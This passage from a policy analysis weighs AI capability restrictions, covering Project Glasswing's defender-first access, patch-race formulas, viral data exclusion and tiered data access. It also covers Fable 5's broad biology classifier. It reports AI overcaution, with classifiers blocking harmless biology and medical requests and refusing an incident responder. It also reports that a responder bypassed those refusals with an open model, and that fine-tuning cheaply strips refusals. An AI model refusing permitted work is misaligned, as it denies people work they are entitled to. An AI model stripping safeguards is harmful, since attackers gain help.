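Laboratories filed 727 reports of possible losses or releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved theft. Investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments and concluded that a shipping company had destroyed the sample. These figures are reassuring, but nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules. Morse, who co-chaired the committee that designed the framework for the first rules, accepts that their effect on terrorism is hard to measure. The rules help most with a pathogen like smallpox, which no longer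 circulates in nature, because someone with microbiological training can collect many of the other listed organisms outdoors.

These controls closely resemble trusted access to AI, because they slowed the people they admitted as well as keeping others out. An analyst who counts only rejected applicants would miss that slowdown. If checks and paperwork take away a fifth of an approved user's benefit, that fifth belongs in the blocked share, s. The burden could be lighter for AI, since a provider can log requests automatically while a laboratory has to count vials. It could also be heavier if a classifier keeps interrupting approved work. The cost ratios don't apply to AI, because they reflect locks, laboratory animals and containment rooms.

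### Biases in both directions

People see the drawbacks of a restriction every day but usually can't see the harm it prevents. A biologist who gets a refusal from a model can post it online within a minute. If a refusal stops an attack, the provider may never find out. If no pathogens are stolen, the record looks the same whether the rules deterred ten thieves or none. An estimate that relies on complaints and recorded incidents will therefore tend to make withholding look worse than it is.

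Officials may make the opposite mistake, because they are more likely to be blamed for a leak than for an invention that nobody made. In the wartime secrecy programme, one agency's recommendation was enough to impose an order, but all four agencies had to agree before the office would lift it. An official of the time wrote that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. Inventors could not appeal, so officials faced little pressure to lift them.

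Companies that hope to sell a technology often produce the forecasts of its benefits, and forecasters can easily count everything people will do with it while forgetting what they would have done without it. The choice of method can also matter as much as the facts. O'Connor and colleagues valued GPS in telecommunications at $81 billion based on what companies would pay for radio spectrum, and at $686 billion based on what consumers would pay for faster service. Their headline total uses the larger number. If estimates for a system that had been in use for decades can differ more than eightfold, the worked example's sixteenfold range for a new AI model is not excessive.

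Yet forecasts can also be far too low, because nobody can list uses that don't exist yet. The White House's *President Clinton* (2000), a fact sheet from the day the US government stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal, reported 4 million GPS users and forecast that the market would grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion in three years. It listed navigation, farming, mining and several other uses, but left out the whole category of mobile phone services. O'Connor and colleagues later valued phone and other consumer location services at $216 billion. The two figures don't show how large the error was, because the first measures market sales and the second measures economic benefits.

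Multiplying every forecast by a similar factor would be a mistake. People remember GPS because it succeeded, but many technologies with equally confident backers came to little. Unforeseen uses can also be harmful. It is fairer to leave unforeseen benefits and harms out of the central estimate, state that they are omitted, and then check whether a modest allowance for either would change the decision.

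An analyst who can't see the harm a restriction averts can still calculate how much it would have to avert to justify its cost. In the worked example, the restriction costs $40 million. To break even against an attack that would do $10 billion of damage, it must lower the chance of that attack by 0.4 percentage points over the nine months. Nobody can measure such a small change directly, but people can debate whether it is plausible, given what attackers could already do and how soon they would find a substitute.

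## Giving defenders the capability first

A developer can let selected defenders use a model before releasing it to the public. During this defender-first window, some beneficial users already have the model, so fewer of its benefits are lost, and they can fix weaknesses before attackers have a comparable tool for finding them.

Early access only helps defenders if they install fixes before attackers get a similar model. A hospital that learns of a flaw in April but installs the fix in December is still exposed if attackers get one in September.

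### Disclosure deadlines and the order of inventions

People who find software flaws have long used a similar delay, usually telling the vendor privately and waiting before they publish. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises a model by Arora, Telang and Xu of how long that wait should be. In the model, a coordinator sets the publication date and the vendor decides when to ship a patch. The best policy is a deadline somewhere between publishing immediately, which lets attackers use the flaw before there is a fix, and never publishing, which gives the vendor little reason to hurry.

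The industry convention is to wait about 90 days before publishing a flaw. Anthropic follows this convention for the flaws its models find, but if a patch comes sooner, it publishes around 45 days after the patch so that users have time to install it.

Landolt and colleagues point out that this system works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the vendor can patch it before anyone else finds it, and attackers need a long time to work out the flaw from the patch. AI weakens all three conditions because several people with similar models can find the same flaw independently, and a model can turn a published fix into an attack within hours.

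Sandbrink and colleagues proposed in 2022 that governments and other funders practice differential technology development, which means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up those that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it. A model that finds software flaws both reduces and increases risk, so its developer can't speed up one effect and delay the other by timing the technology alone, but it can choose who gets the model first.

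### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

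Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon, and it had no safeguards it trusted to block the model's most dangerous outputs. It therefore gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Most of this support paid for use of the model, which can find flaws and write patches, rather than for the people who had to check and release the fixes.

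Within weeks, finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty. According to Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

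Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects, where fixes came much more slowly. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Many were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports, so Anthropic or an outside security firm usually reproduced each flaw before reporting it, which also took time.

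Anthropic also said the number was low because most of the maintainers were still early in their 90 days and some may have fixed flaws without announcing it. It reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The new group covered industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes installed. TNW (2026) reports that in August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software,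 including patching live flaws in widely used projects.

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. It later assessed GLM-5.3 and concluded that at least one company had such a model after about three months. A leading developer may overestimate how long its lead will last, and defenders who planned around this forecast would have had less time than they expected.

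### How many flaws got fixed

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic based this number on a survey of only some partners and thinks the true effect is at least five times higher. But verified flaws may not have been fixed, so the total is weak evidence of how much safer the software became.

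The open-source programme provides better evidence on fixes. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded the totals from May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them on a public dashboard.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
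| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. "Patched" here means that the maintainers released a fix, which many users may not have installed. However, Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check. Some of these are probably mistaken, so maintainers may have fixed a larger share of the real flaws than the table suggests.

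Checking is also slow. By November, outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws. They judged 94% of those to be real, so the rest probably include thousands more real flaws, although duplicates would reduce the number.

Some outside researchers think even these figures are too favourable. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, against 629 on the dashboard. The two counts already differed in September, at 202 and 421. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor.

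The severity ratings may be inflated as well. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had already patched before Anthropic reported them. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in May that Anthropic was asking people to trust results without releasing the details. Publishing the details early would have helped attackers, but Anthropic could explain the gap between the two counts of fixes without revealing any open flaw.

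VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and it doubts that the flaws are as dangerous as the launch suggested. That doubt is reasonable, but the number would also be low if a programme fixed flaws before attackers noticed them.

### The chance of finishing in time

Commey provides a formula for judging whether a window is likely to work. Defenders have to deploy protection before the adversary gets a substitute and before the developer releases the model publicly. In the formula, μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection (so they take 1/μ on average), λ is the rate at which the adversary gets a substitute, and τ is the length of the window.

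If both rates are constant, the chance that defenders finish in a brief interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that the adversary still has no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two, and adding up the results from the start of the window to its end, gives

μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat the adversary if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

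The UK institute puts the lag between closed models and comparable open ones at 4 to 7 months. If the adversary waits 5.5 months on average, the midpoint of that range, the chances of protection in time are as follows.

| Average time to deploy protection | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | No closing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 3 months | 51% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
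| 12 months | 17% | 25% | 30% | 31% |

Faster patching helps far more than a longer window. A defender who takes a year on average to patch has a 25% chance of patching in time with a six-month window. Doubling the window raises this only to 30%, while cutting the patching time to three months raises it to 62%. In a more extreme case from Commey, defenders need two years on average and the adversary needs three months. A year-long window then gives defenders about an 11% chance, and keeping the model private for ever would hardly improve it.

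A lag between release dates only roughly approximates an adversary's waiting time. With three-month patching and a six-month window, the 62% falls to 40% if the adversary's average wait is two months and rises to 73% if it is a year.

The 62% is also an average over very different outcomes, because the same adversary threatens every unpatched system. If it gets a substitute after one month, defenders will have protected only about 28% of the systems. If it still has none after six months, they will have protected 86%. Defenders who want to limit the harm from an early substitute should fix the most dangerous flaws first instead of working through the list in order.

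### What the patching figures imply

Glasswing's open-source results look worse than the slowest row in the table. Between May and November, maintainers patched about 100 reported flaws a month while an average of about 3,000 were waiting. At that pace, they patch around 3% of the backlog each month, which means an average wait of 30 months and an 11% chance of finishing within a six-month window.

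This estimate is crude because it assumes that the backlog grew steadily and includes mistaken reports and minor flaws that nobody may ever fix. Maintainers seem to deal with serious flaws sooner, since by May they had patched 14% of those but only 6% of all reported flaws. However, the estimate leaves out the time users take to install a patch after it comes out.

Organisations can fix flaws much faster in code they control than in open-source software, where a fix usually depends on a volunteer and a private disclosure process. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, using a scanning product that ran on the public model Opus 4.7.

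The median time to completely fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting is 43 days, up from 32, according to Aspen Digital, a technology policy group. If fixes happen at a constant rate, that median corresponds to an average of about two months, which would give defenders a 72% chance in a six-month window. Organisations have a strong reason to fix these flaws quickly, so the figure is probably too optimistic for other flaws.

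Giving defenders early access seems to suit a browser maker or a cloud company, which can write a fix and send it to users automatically. It does much less for software that depends on a few volunteers, or for equipment that nobody updates. A better tool for finding flaws may only add to the volunteers' list of flaws to fix. They need people to check reports, write patches and test them, and paying for that work may protect users more than another month of restricted access.

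### How long to keep the window open

Landolt and colleagues model the choice of window length as a game. A laboratory first decides how many weeks to keep a new model from attackers. Then a defender and an attacker race over each flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the defender's patch, and build an exploit.

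Because the defender has more steps, giving both sides a better model doesn't help the defender much. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses barely change. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone for a time brings the frequency back to 0.27. The defender benefits from having a better model than the attacker, which neither public release nor complete secrecy provides.

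The best window was 24 weeks (168 days) for two flaws and 12 weeks for one. Both numbers depend on assumptions, so they don't measure how long Glasswing should have lasted. Landolt and colleagues had to assume a cost for each week of delay, and they estimated each model's skills using a panel of five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1. They also assumed that attackers stay one generation behind until the laboratory releases its model. But GLM-5.3 arrived after about five months, so attackers could have had a substitute before a real 168-day window ended.

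The game is more convincing about where defenders lose time. Its results depended most on how quickly defenders could write and test patches. Installation speed also mattered, because attackers gained nothing from studying patches if users installed them within about two weeks.

Glasswing also lacked the fixed deadline of ordinary disclosure, which gives vendors a reason to hurry because they know a flaw will become public in 90 days. Anthropic tied general release to having strong enough safeguards, so its partners had no date to work towards. Their real deadline was the unknown date of a rival's release.

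### Who gets the head start

By June about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The small group can still protect many others, because a fix from Microsoft or Apple reaches their customers. The group's access does little for a company with custom software that only its own staff can repair.

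Defenders outside the group may at least be able to use what members learn. In May, Anthropic changed the programme's rules so that partners could share important findings outside it. Lawmakers and others had argued that keeping the findings inside could put smaller organisations at a disadvantage (Quartz, 2026). Wider sharing lets more defenders act, but each warning also increases the chance that an attacker learns of a flaw before it is fixed.

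Admitting more organisations involves a similar trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker use the model. Fifty members then add 0.5 a year to the adversary's substitution rate, and 200 add 2.0. With three-month patching and a six-month window, the chance of protection in time is 58% for the smaller group and 48% for the larger. The larger group may still prevent more harm, because four times as many organisations are fixing their systems.

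A developer can reduce this risk by sharing results without sharing the model. In August, Anthropic began running its scanning product on Mythos 5. Customers submit code they own and get back a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but SecurityWeek reports that they never work with the model directly. This suits a company that wants to check its own software but is less useful to someone who has to investigate an attack.

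### When hosted models refuse a defender

In July 2026, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the records of an attack on its systems, so its response team switched to GLM-5.2. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the models' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

The team used the open model to do an analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the attacker's data and the passwords and keys in the logs also stayed inside the company.

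Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. This is sensible advice for organisations with the staff and hardware to follow it, but others would need a security company to keep a model ready for them.

Others drew broader conclusions. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do easily. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that open models are the fastest way to give defenders what they need. Hugging Face depends on open models, and it wrote in its own incident report that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

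This single incident can't show how many attackers the same safeguards stop. Hugging Face also had unusually good alternatives, since hosting AI models is its business. A less prepared team might have lost days or found a hosted provider willing to help.

Trusted access could solve part of the problem. Anthropic's October programme has a tier for defensive work that covers incident response and the analysis of malicious software. But in a test of 50 cyber tasks reported by The Hacker News, the safeguards still blocked 46 for users in that tier, compared with all 50 for ordinary users and none for users approved to carry out authorised attacks. Those tasks may resemble attacks more closely than log analysis does, so a provider should also test its safeguards on records from real incidents. It should approve likely responders in advance too, because a team that needs an answer in hours can't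 wait several days for its application to be approved.

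## Restricting biological capabilities

Biology has few fixes as quick as a software patch, so early access for defenders helps less there than in cybersecurity. Developers have therefore put more effort into limiting what their models can do in biology. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data or block requests to a trained model, and governments can control who gets the material. Which measures make sense depends on the kind of model.

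### General assistants and specialised models

A general assistant such as Claude answers questions in ordinary language. It can explain a test result to a patient, support a doctor with a clinical task, or help a scientist work out why an experiment failed. A specialised biological model is trained on genetic or protein sequences. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in the United States built with several partners, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The open version of ESM3, a protein-design model, was trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins. Models like these score sequences or write new ones, but they can't explain how to run a laboratory.

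Genome models and general assistants are both useful in medicine. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that Evo 2 can help classify variants with unknown effects in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Researchers have also used genome models to design phages, viruses that infect bacteria and might treat antibiotic-resistant infections. ScienceBlog reports that sixteen of these designs, about 5.6%, multiplied and suppressed the target bacteria without harming unrelated strains. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, a general assistant, made parts of the company's own drug-design work about ten times faster.

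An attacker would also use the two kinds differently. A general assistant could help someone who lacks knowledge or gets stuck, although the 2025 laboratory trial found no significant effect on whether novices finished the work. A specialised model would be little use to a novice, who wouldn't know what to ask it or what to do with the answer. The worry is that it could help a skilled group design a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, give the example of a model that can predict or generate more transmissible variants of a pandemic virus.

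*From prompts to genomes* points out that a realistic-looking viral genome may do nothing, because it must also copy itself, fit into its shell and suit its host. Most of the phage designs, for example, failed even though skilled researchers chose and tested them.

The line between the two kinds of model is blurring because assistants can now operate specialised tools. RAND has tested whether they can choose the right biology tool for a task and carry out simple operations with it. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source protein tools and asked it to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is often the first step towards a drug. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10% to 15% typical in the field. Restricting one kind of model may therefore achieve less than it seems to if the other kind remains open.

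### Leaving viruses out of training

Developers of specialised models usually release the weights openly, so they can't rely on a classifier to block requests. Several have instead left dangerous material out of the training data, an approach called data exclusion.

The Evo 2 team left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as people, animals and plants) but kept phages. The developers of ESM3's open version removed data related to viruses. According to *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, they also removed some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and filtered harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what proteins do.

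Brixi and colleagues tested whether the exclusion had worked by comparing Evo 2's scores with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins from viruses that infect humans. They found no correlation. On human and bacterial proteins, Evo 2 was competitive with the best comparable models. But nobody trained a version of Evo 2 with the excluded viruses, so the result doesn't show how much of its weakness on viral proteins came from the exclusion.

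Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for another family of models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained the same protein model with and without viral proteins in the data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, with a score of 1 for perfect agreement with laboratory results and 0 for none. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 with the full data, but by only 0.071 without viral proteins. On all other proteins, the gain was about 0.23 either way.

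Exclusion therefore barely reduced performance outside virology, and its effect on viral proteins grew with the size of the model. But most of the loss on the mutation test came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and some other families showed hardly any. The tests also measure how well a model predicts properties of viral proteins, which is only indirectly related to the harm someone could do with it. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet connects this predictive ability to harm for models of this type.

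Researchers who study viruses lose the most from these restrictions. Vaccine designers want to know which mutations will let a virus escape immunity. Gene therapies often use the shell of a harmless virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells, and Evo 2's rule excludes that virus too because it infects human cells. The rule also covers viruses of crops and farm animals, which don't directly endanger people.

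People who track new viruses often find that conventional software fails to recognise a virus's parts, because viruses evolve so fast that a new one may barely resemble any known relative. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* cites biosafety concerns as one of the things that have held back the use of the ESM and Evo models in virology. The paper presents LucaVirus, a model made specifically for viruses. Virologists can use substitutes like this one, but attackers may be able to use them too.

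Further training can restore some of the lost performance, so exclusion tends to slow or deter a capable adversary rather than stop one, as GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* observes. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models, or someone may need to control access to the data.

### Controlling only the riskiest data

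After a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of biological AI. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues took up that call in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026). The fuller proposal by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by what a model could learn from it.

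| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a log of who uses the data |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist or escape detection | Checks on the user's identity |
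| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | What makes a variant of a potential pandemic virus worse than the natural form | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check could leave. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. For the most hazardous data, researchers also could not take away the weights of models they trained on it.

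The proposal tries to avoid some problems that earlier controls on research caused. Scientists have waited months for committees at the US National Institutes of Health to release genetic data, with little chance of appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues would guarantee a deadline for each decision and let researchers appeal to a neutral body. They would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, when quick sharing matters most. Approved users would still spend time on paperwork, as they did under the US rules on dangerous pathogens.

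The main argument for controlling access to data is that it is scarce. Computing power and software are widely available, but measuring how hundreds of mutations change a virus takes money, equipment and expertise. If that data is hard to get, developers also have less reason to worry about releasing a model trained without it. The controls could then inconvenience a small number of virologists and leave everyone else with more open models.

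But the rules would cover only newly created data, not data already in public databases. They are also based on the assumption that a model needs measurements of the effects of viral mutations to predict those effects. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that their scheme would need revision if models can generalise well from such limited data. A laboratory could also move its work to a country without the rules.

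The experiment by Maiwald and colleagues gives some support to narrow controls. When they removed only some viral families from training, performance fell mostly on those families, so the models seem to have needed data on a family to do well on it. This suggests that a control on one dangerous group would do little harm to research on the rest. It also suggests that a list of controlled viruses would protect only against the viruses on it. However, the experiment used ordinary protein sequences, so it doesn't test the stricter levels of the proposal, which mostly concern laboratory measurements.

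These controls aren't aimed at general assistants. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped write the proposal, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the concern isn't the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

### Tiered access to biological models

Some sensitive methods exist only once a developer has combined a model with software, data and other tools. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) proposes an "embargo window" for such cases, lasting from a developer's discovery of a worrying capability until its general release. The window would apply the defender-first approach of Project Glasswing to biology.

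Early access to a model is most clearly useful in DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and AI design tools can produce sequences that are harder for the screening software to recognise. If screening companies get a new model early, they can find such gaps and update their software before the model spreads. A few weeks of early access would help little with diagnostic tests, which a laboratory may need months to validate, or with vaccines, which take longer still.

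An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for US developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order concerns cybersecurity, and Trump et al. think 30 days would be a poor guide for biology. They would prefer the access period to end when a defined task is complete, such as an audit or an update to screening software.

OpenAI already offers trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense, a programme for approved developers and government partners working on biodefence and public health. Trump and colleagues welcome this but worry about who gets access. Software security depends heavily on a few large companies, whereas biological expertise is spread across hospitals, universities, public-health laboratories and DNA companies in many countries. If a developer admits mainly its own customers and its own government, it may exclude the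 people best able to reduce the risk, and the restriction may mostly protect its business.

### Fable 5's launch with biology blocked

General assistants pose a different problem, because a hospital patient, a drug designer and an attacker may all use the same one. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users saw a notice of the switch and usually still got an answer.

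Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it broadened the restrictions because it was worried about well-resourced attackers who might want help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

As an example of the second point, Anthropic described a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapists use to deliver genes. The models had to predict how genetic changes would affect how the virus's shell assembles, using unpublished candidates from a gene-therapy company. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models even though nobody had trained them for the task. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

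Some evidence also supports the first concern. Campbell's September article, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (2026), covers a collection of misuse cases that Anthropic had published. If trained scientists are among those misusing the model, a provider can't treat scientific credentials as proof that a request is safe.

The block was wide partly by design. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifier to block dual-use requests plus a safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless. Such a margin allows for mistakes by the classifier and for attackers who disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. A wide margin is also quicker to build than a precise classifier, which needs detailed rules, expert review, new training data and more testing.

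Anthropic reported at launch that its safeguards for all topics combined affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Biologists could still have been heavily affected. If 3% of sessions had concerned biology and the classifier had rerouted all of them, the overall figure could have remained below 5%. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers once they learned of the rerouting.

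### The August change

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, described harmless uses in much more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier rerouted about 85% fewer biology-related requests. Most people with questions about symptoms, test results or school biology could now use Fable 5, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests that the classifier still rerouted went to the newer Opus 5.

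Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Anthropic said plainly that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

In September, Anthropic described the same improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer interventions on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Professional biologists' losses did not necessarily fall by as much, and a virologist may have noticed almost no difference. The change removed the blocks with the weakest security justification, since a question about a blood test is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

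Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a rate of missed dangerous requests with the change. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from telling dangerous requests from harmless ones more accurately, and how much came from blocking less of everything. To use invented numbers, two classifiers could both cut false positives by 85% while one misses one dangerous request in 1,000 and the other misses one in 20, and readers of Anthropic's announcement couldn't tell which one they had been given.

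There is a reasonable case for keeping some test results private, because details of what gets through could help an attacker. An overall rate reveals much less than examples do, and Anthropic could give the details to an independent auditor. A published rate would still describe only the test set, since attackers will try things the testers didn't think of.

Researchers also face some smaller burdens. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check files and search results as well as the user's message, so a paper that a scientist uploads can trigger a block. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, the provider charges customers billed by use for biology requests that it stops before any answer appears. It charges separately for the answer from Opus, with a credit for part of the extra cost. A researcher can therefore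 be charged for a harmless request that the classifier blocks by mistake.

### What rerouting costs a biologist

How much a biologist loses depends on how much worse the substitute model is, and that gap has changed several times since the launch. Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, gives a rough measure of the gap.

| Fable model | Score | Opus model at the time | Score |
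|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 24.7% | Opus 5 | 29.0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | Opus 5 | 29.0% |
| Fable 5.2 | 74.6% | Opus 5.5 | 58.7% |

Once Opus 5 was available, a scientist whose request Fable 5 redirected to it may have lost nothing on work of this kind, because the difference between the two models' scores is small enough to be chance. In September, Fable 5.1 scored much higher than Opus, but life-science research requests still went to Opus. The test doesn't measure only biology, so the gap for a virologist could be larger or smaller.

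Protein design is closer to what the classifiers block. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November, reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on designing new binders and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. But ordinary users get Opus with its safeguards on, so for protein designers the safeguards may now matter more than the choice of model. The small gap between the models also means that sending a dangerous request to Opus 5.5 offers little protection unless Opus's own safeguards stop it.

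By late November, vetted life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Those without this access still faced restrictions. When Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted places to scientists around the world, it said that researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use Opus models for now.

### Delay for everyone or a block for some

Anthropic defends the wide block by saying the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from all users for weeks or months. The timing fits this claim, since the better classifier arrived about eight weeks after the launch. It might have taken longer without a public release, because developers learn from real use where a classifier goes wrong.

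If the only options were the block and a delay, the block was clearly better. It gave programmers, teachers and accountants Fable 5 two months earlier. Biologists were better off too, because they could use the model for programming, writing and everything else outside the blocked fields, while a delay would have left them without it entirely.

But Anthropic could have vetted a few hundred vaccine and drug researchers before June, which would have avoided much of the loss while keeping the same wide block for the public. It let its cybersecurity partners use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards on launch day, and promised biologists a similar programme in the following weeks. In September it had enrolled only the first participants. Vetting biologists may well be harder than vetting security firms, because Anthropic had worked with many of the firms since April, but it knew before the launch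 that it would need to vet biologists too.

A block on a minority of users is also easier to leave in place than a delay for everyone. A company that can't sell its best model at all has a strong reason to finish the safeguards quickly. Once most customers have the model, the pressure comes mainly from the people still locked out, and the August change helped the much larger group with everyday health questions first. Anthropic has a commercial reason to win over drug companies, and it says that AI can do the most good in biology and medicine, which should keep some pressure on it.

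The comparison with a general delay was a good reason to launch with a wide block in June, but it also becomes less relevant over time. In December, when everyone else has had a Fable model for months, unblocking virology or molecular design would no longer delay anybody. The case for the remaining block now depends on how much it reduces misuse and how many legitimate researchers can get vetted access. If researchers can't get access, patients may also wait longer for the treatments those researchers are working on.

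## Deciding whether to publish model weights

Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's biology block in August because the model runs on the company's own servers. If it had published the weights in June, it would have had no block left to adjust. A developer considering publishing weights therefore has to judge beforehand, from tests and forecasts, whether the gain to users is worth a permanent loss of control.

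### What users gain and what the developer gives up

Most of the benefits of open weights come from the developer's loss of control over how the model is used. A clinic can run the model on its own computers and keep patient records in the building, but an attacker can also run it without any provider seeing the requests.

Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a company's products, but it can also remove the model's refusals. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China put the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

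Someone with a copy of a model's weights can keep using the same version for years, even if the provider changes or retires the hosted model. This helps a scientist who needs to repeat an experiment or a company that has tested its product on one version, but any faults in that version also remain in the copy.

In June 2026, the United States briefly put export controls on Fable 5, which reminded foreign customers of the risk of depending on a provider. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that companies could install on their own machines. The city government of Rio de Janeiro followed one day after that with an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare treats both releases as responses to American policy. That may be true of the advertising, but training a model takes longer than a day or two.

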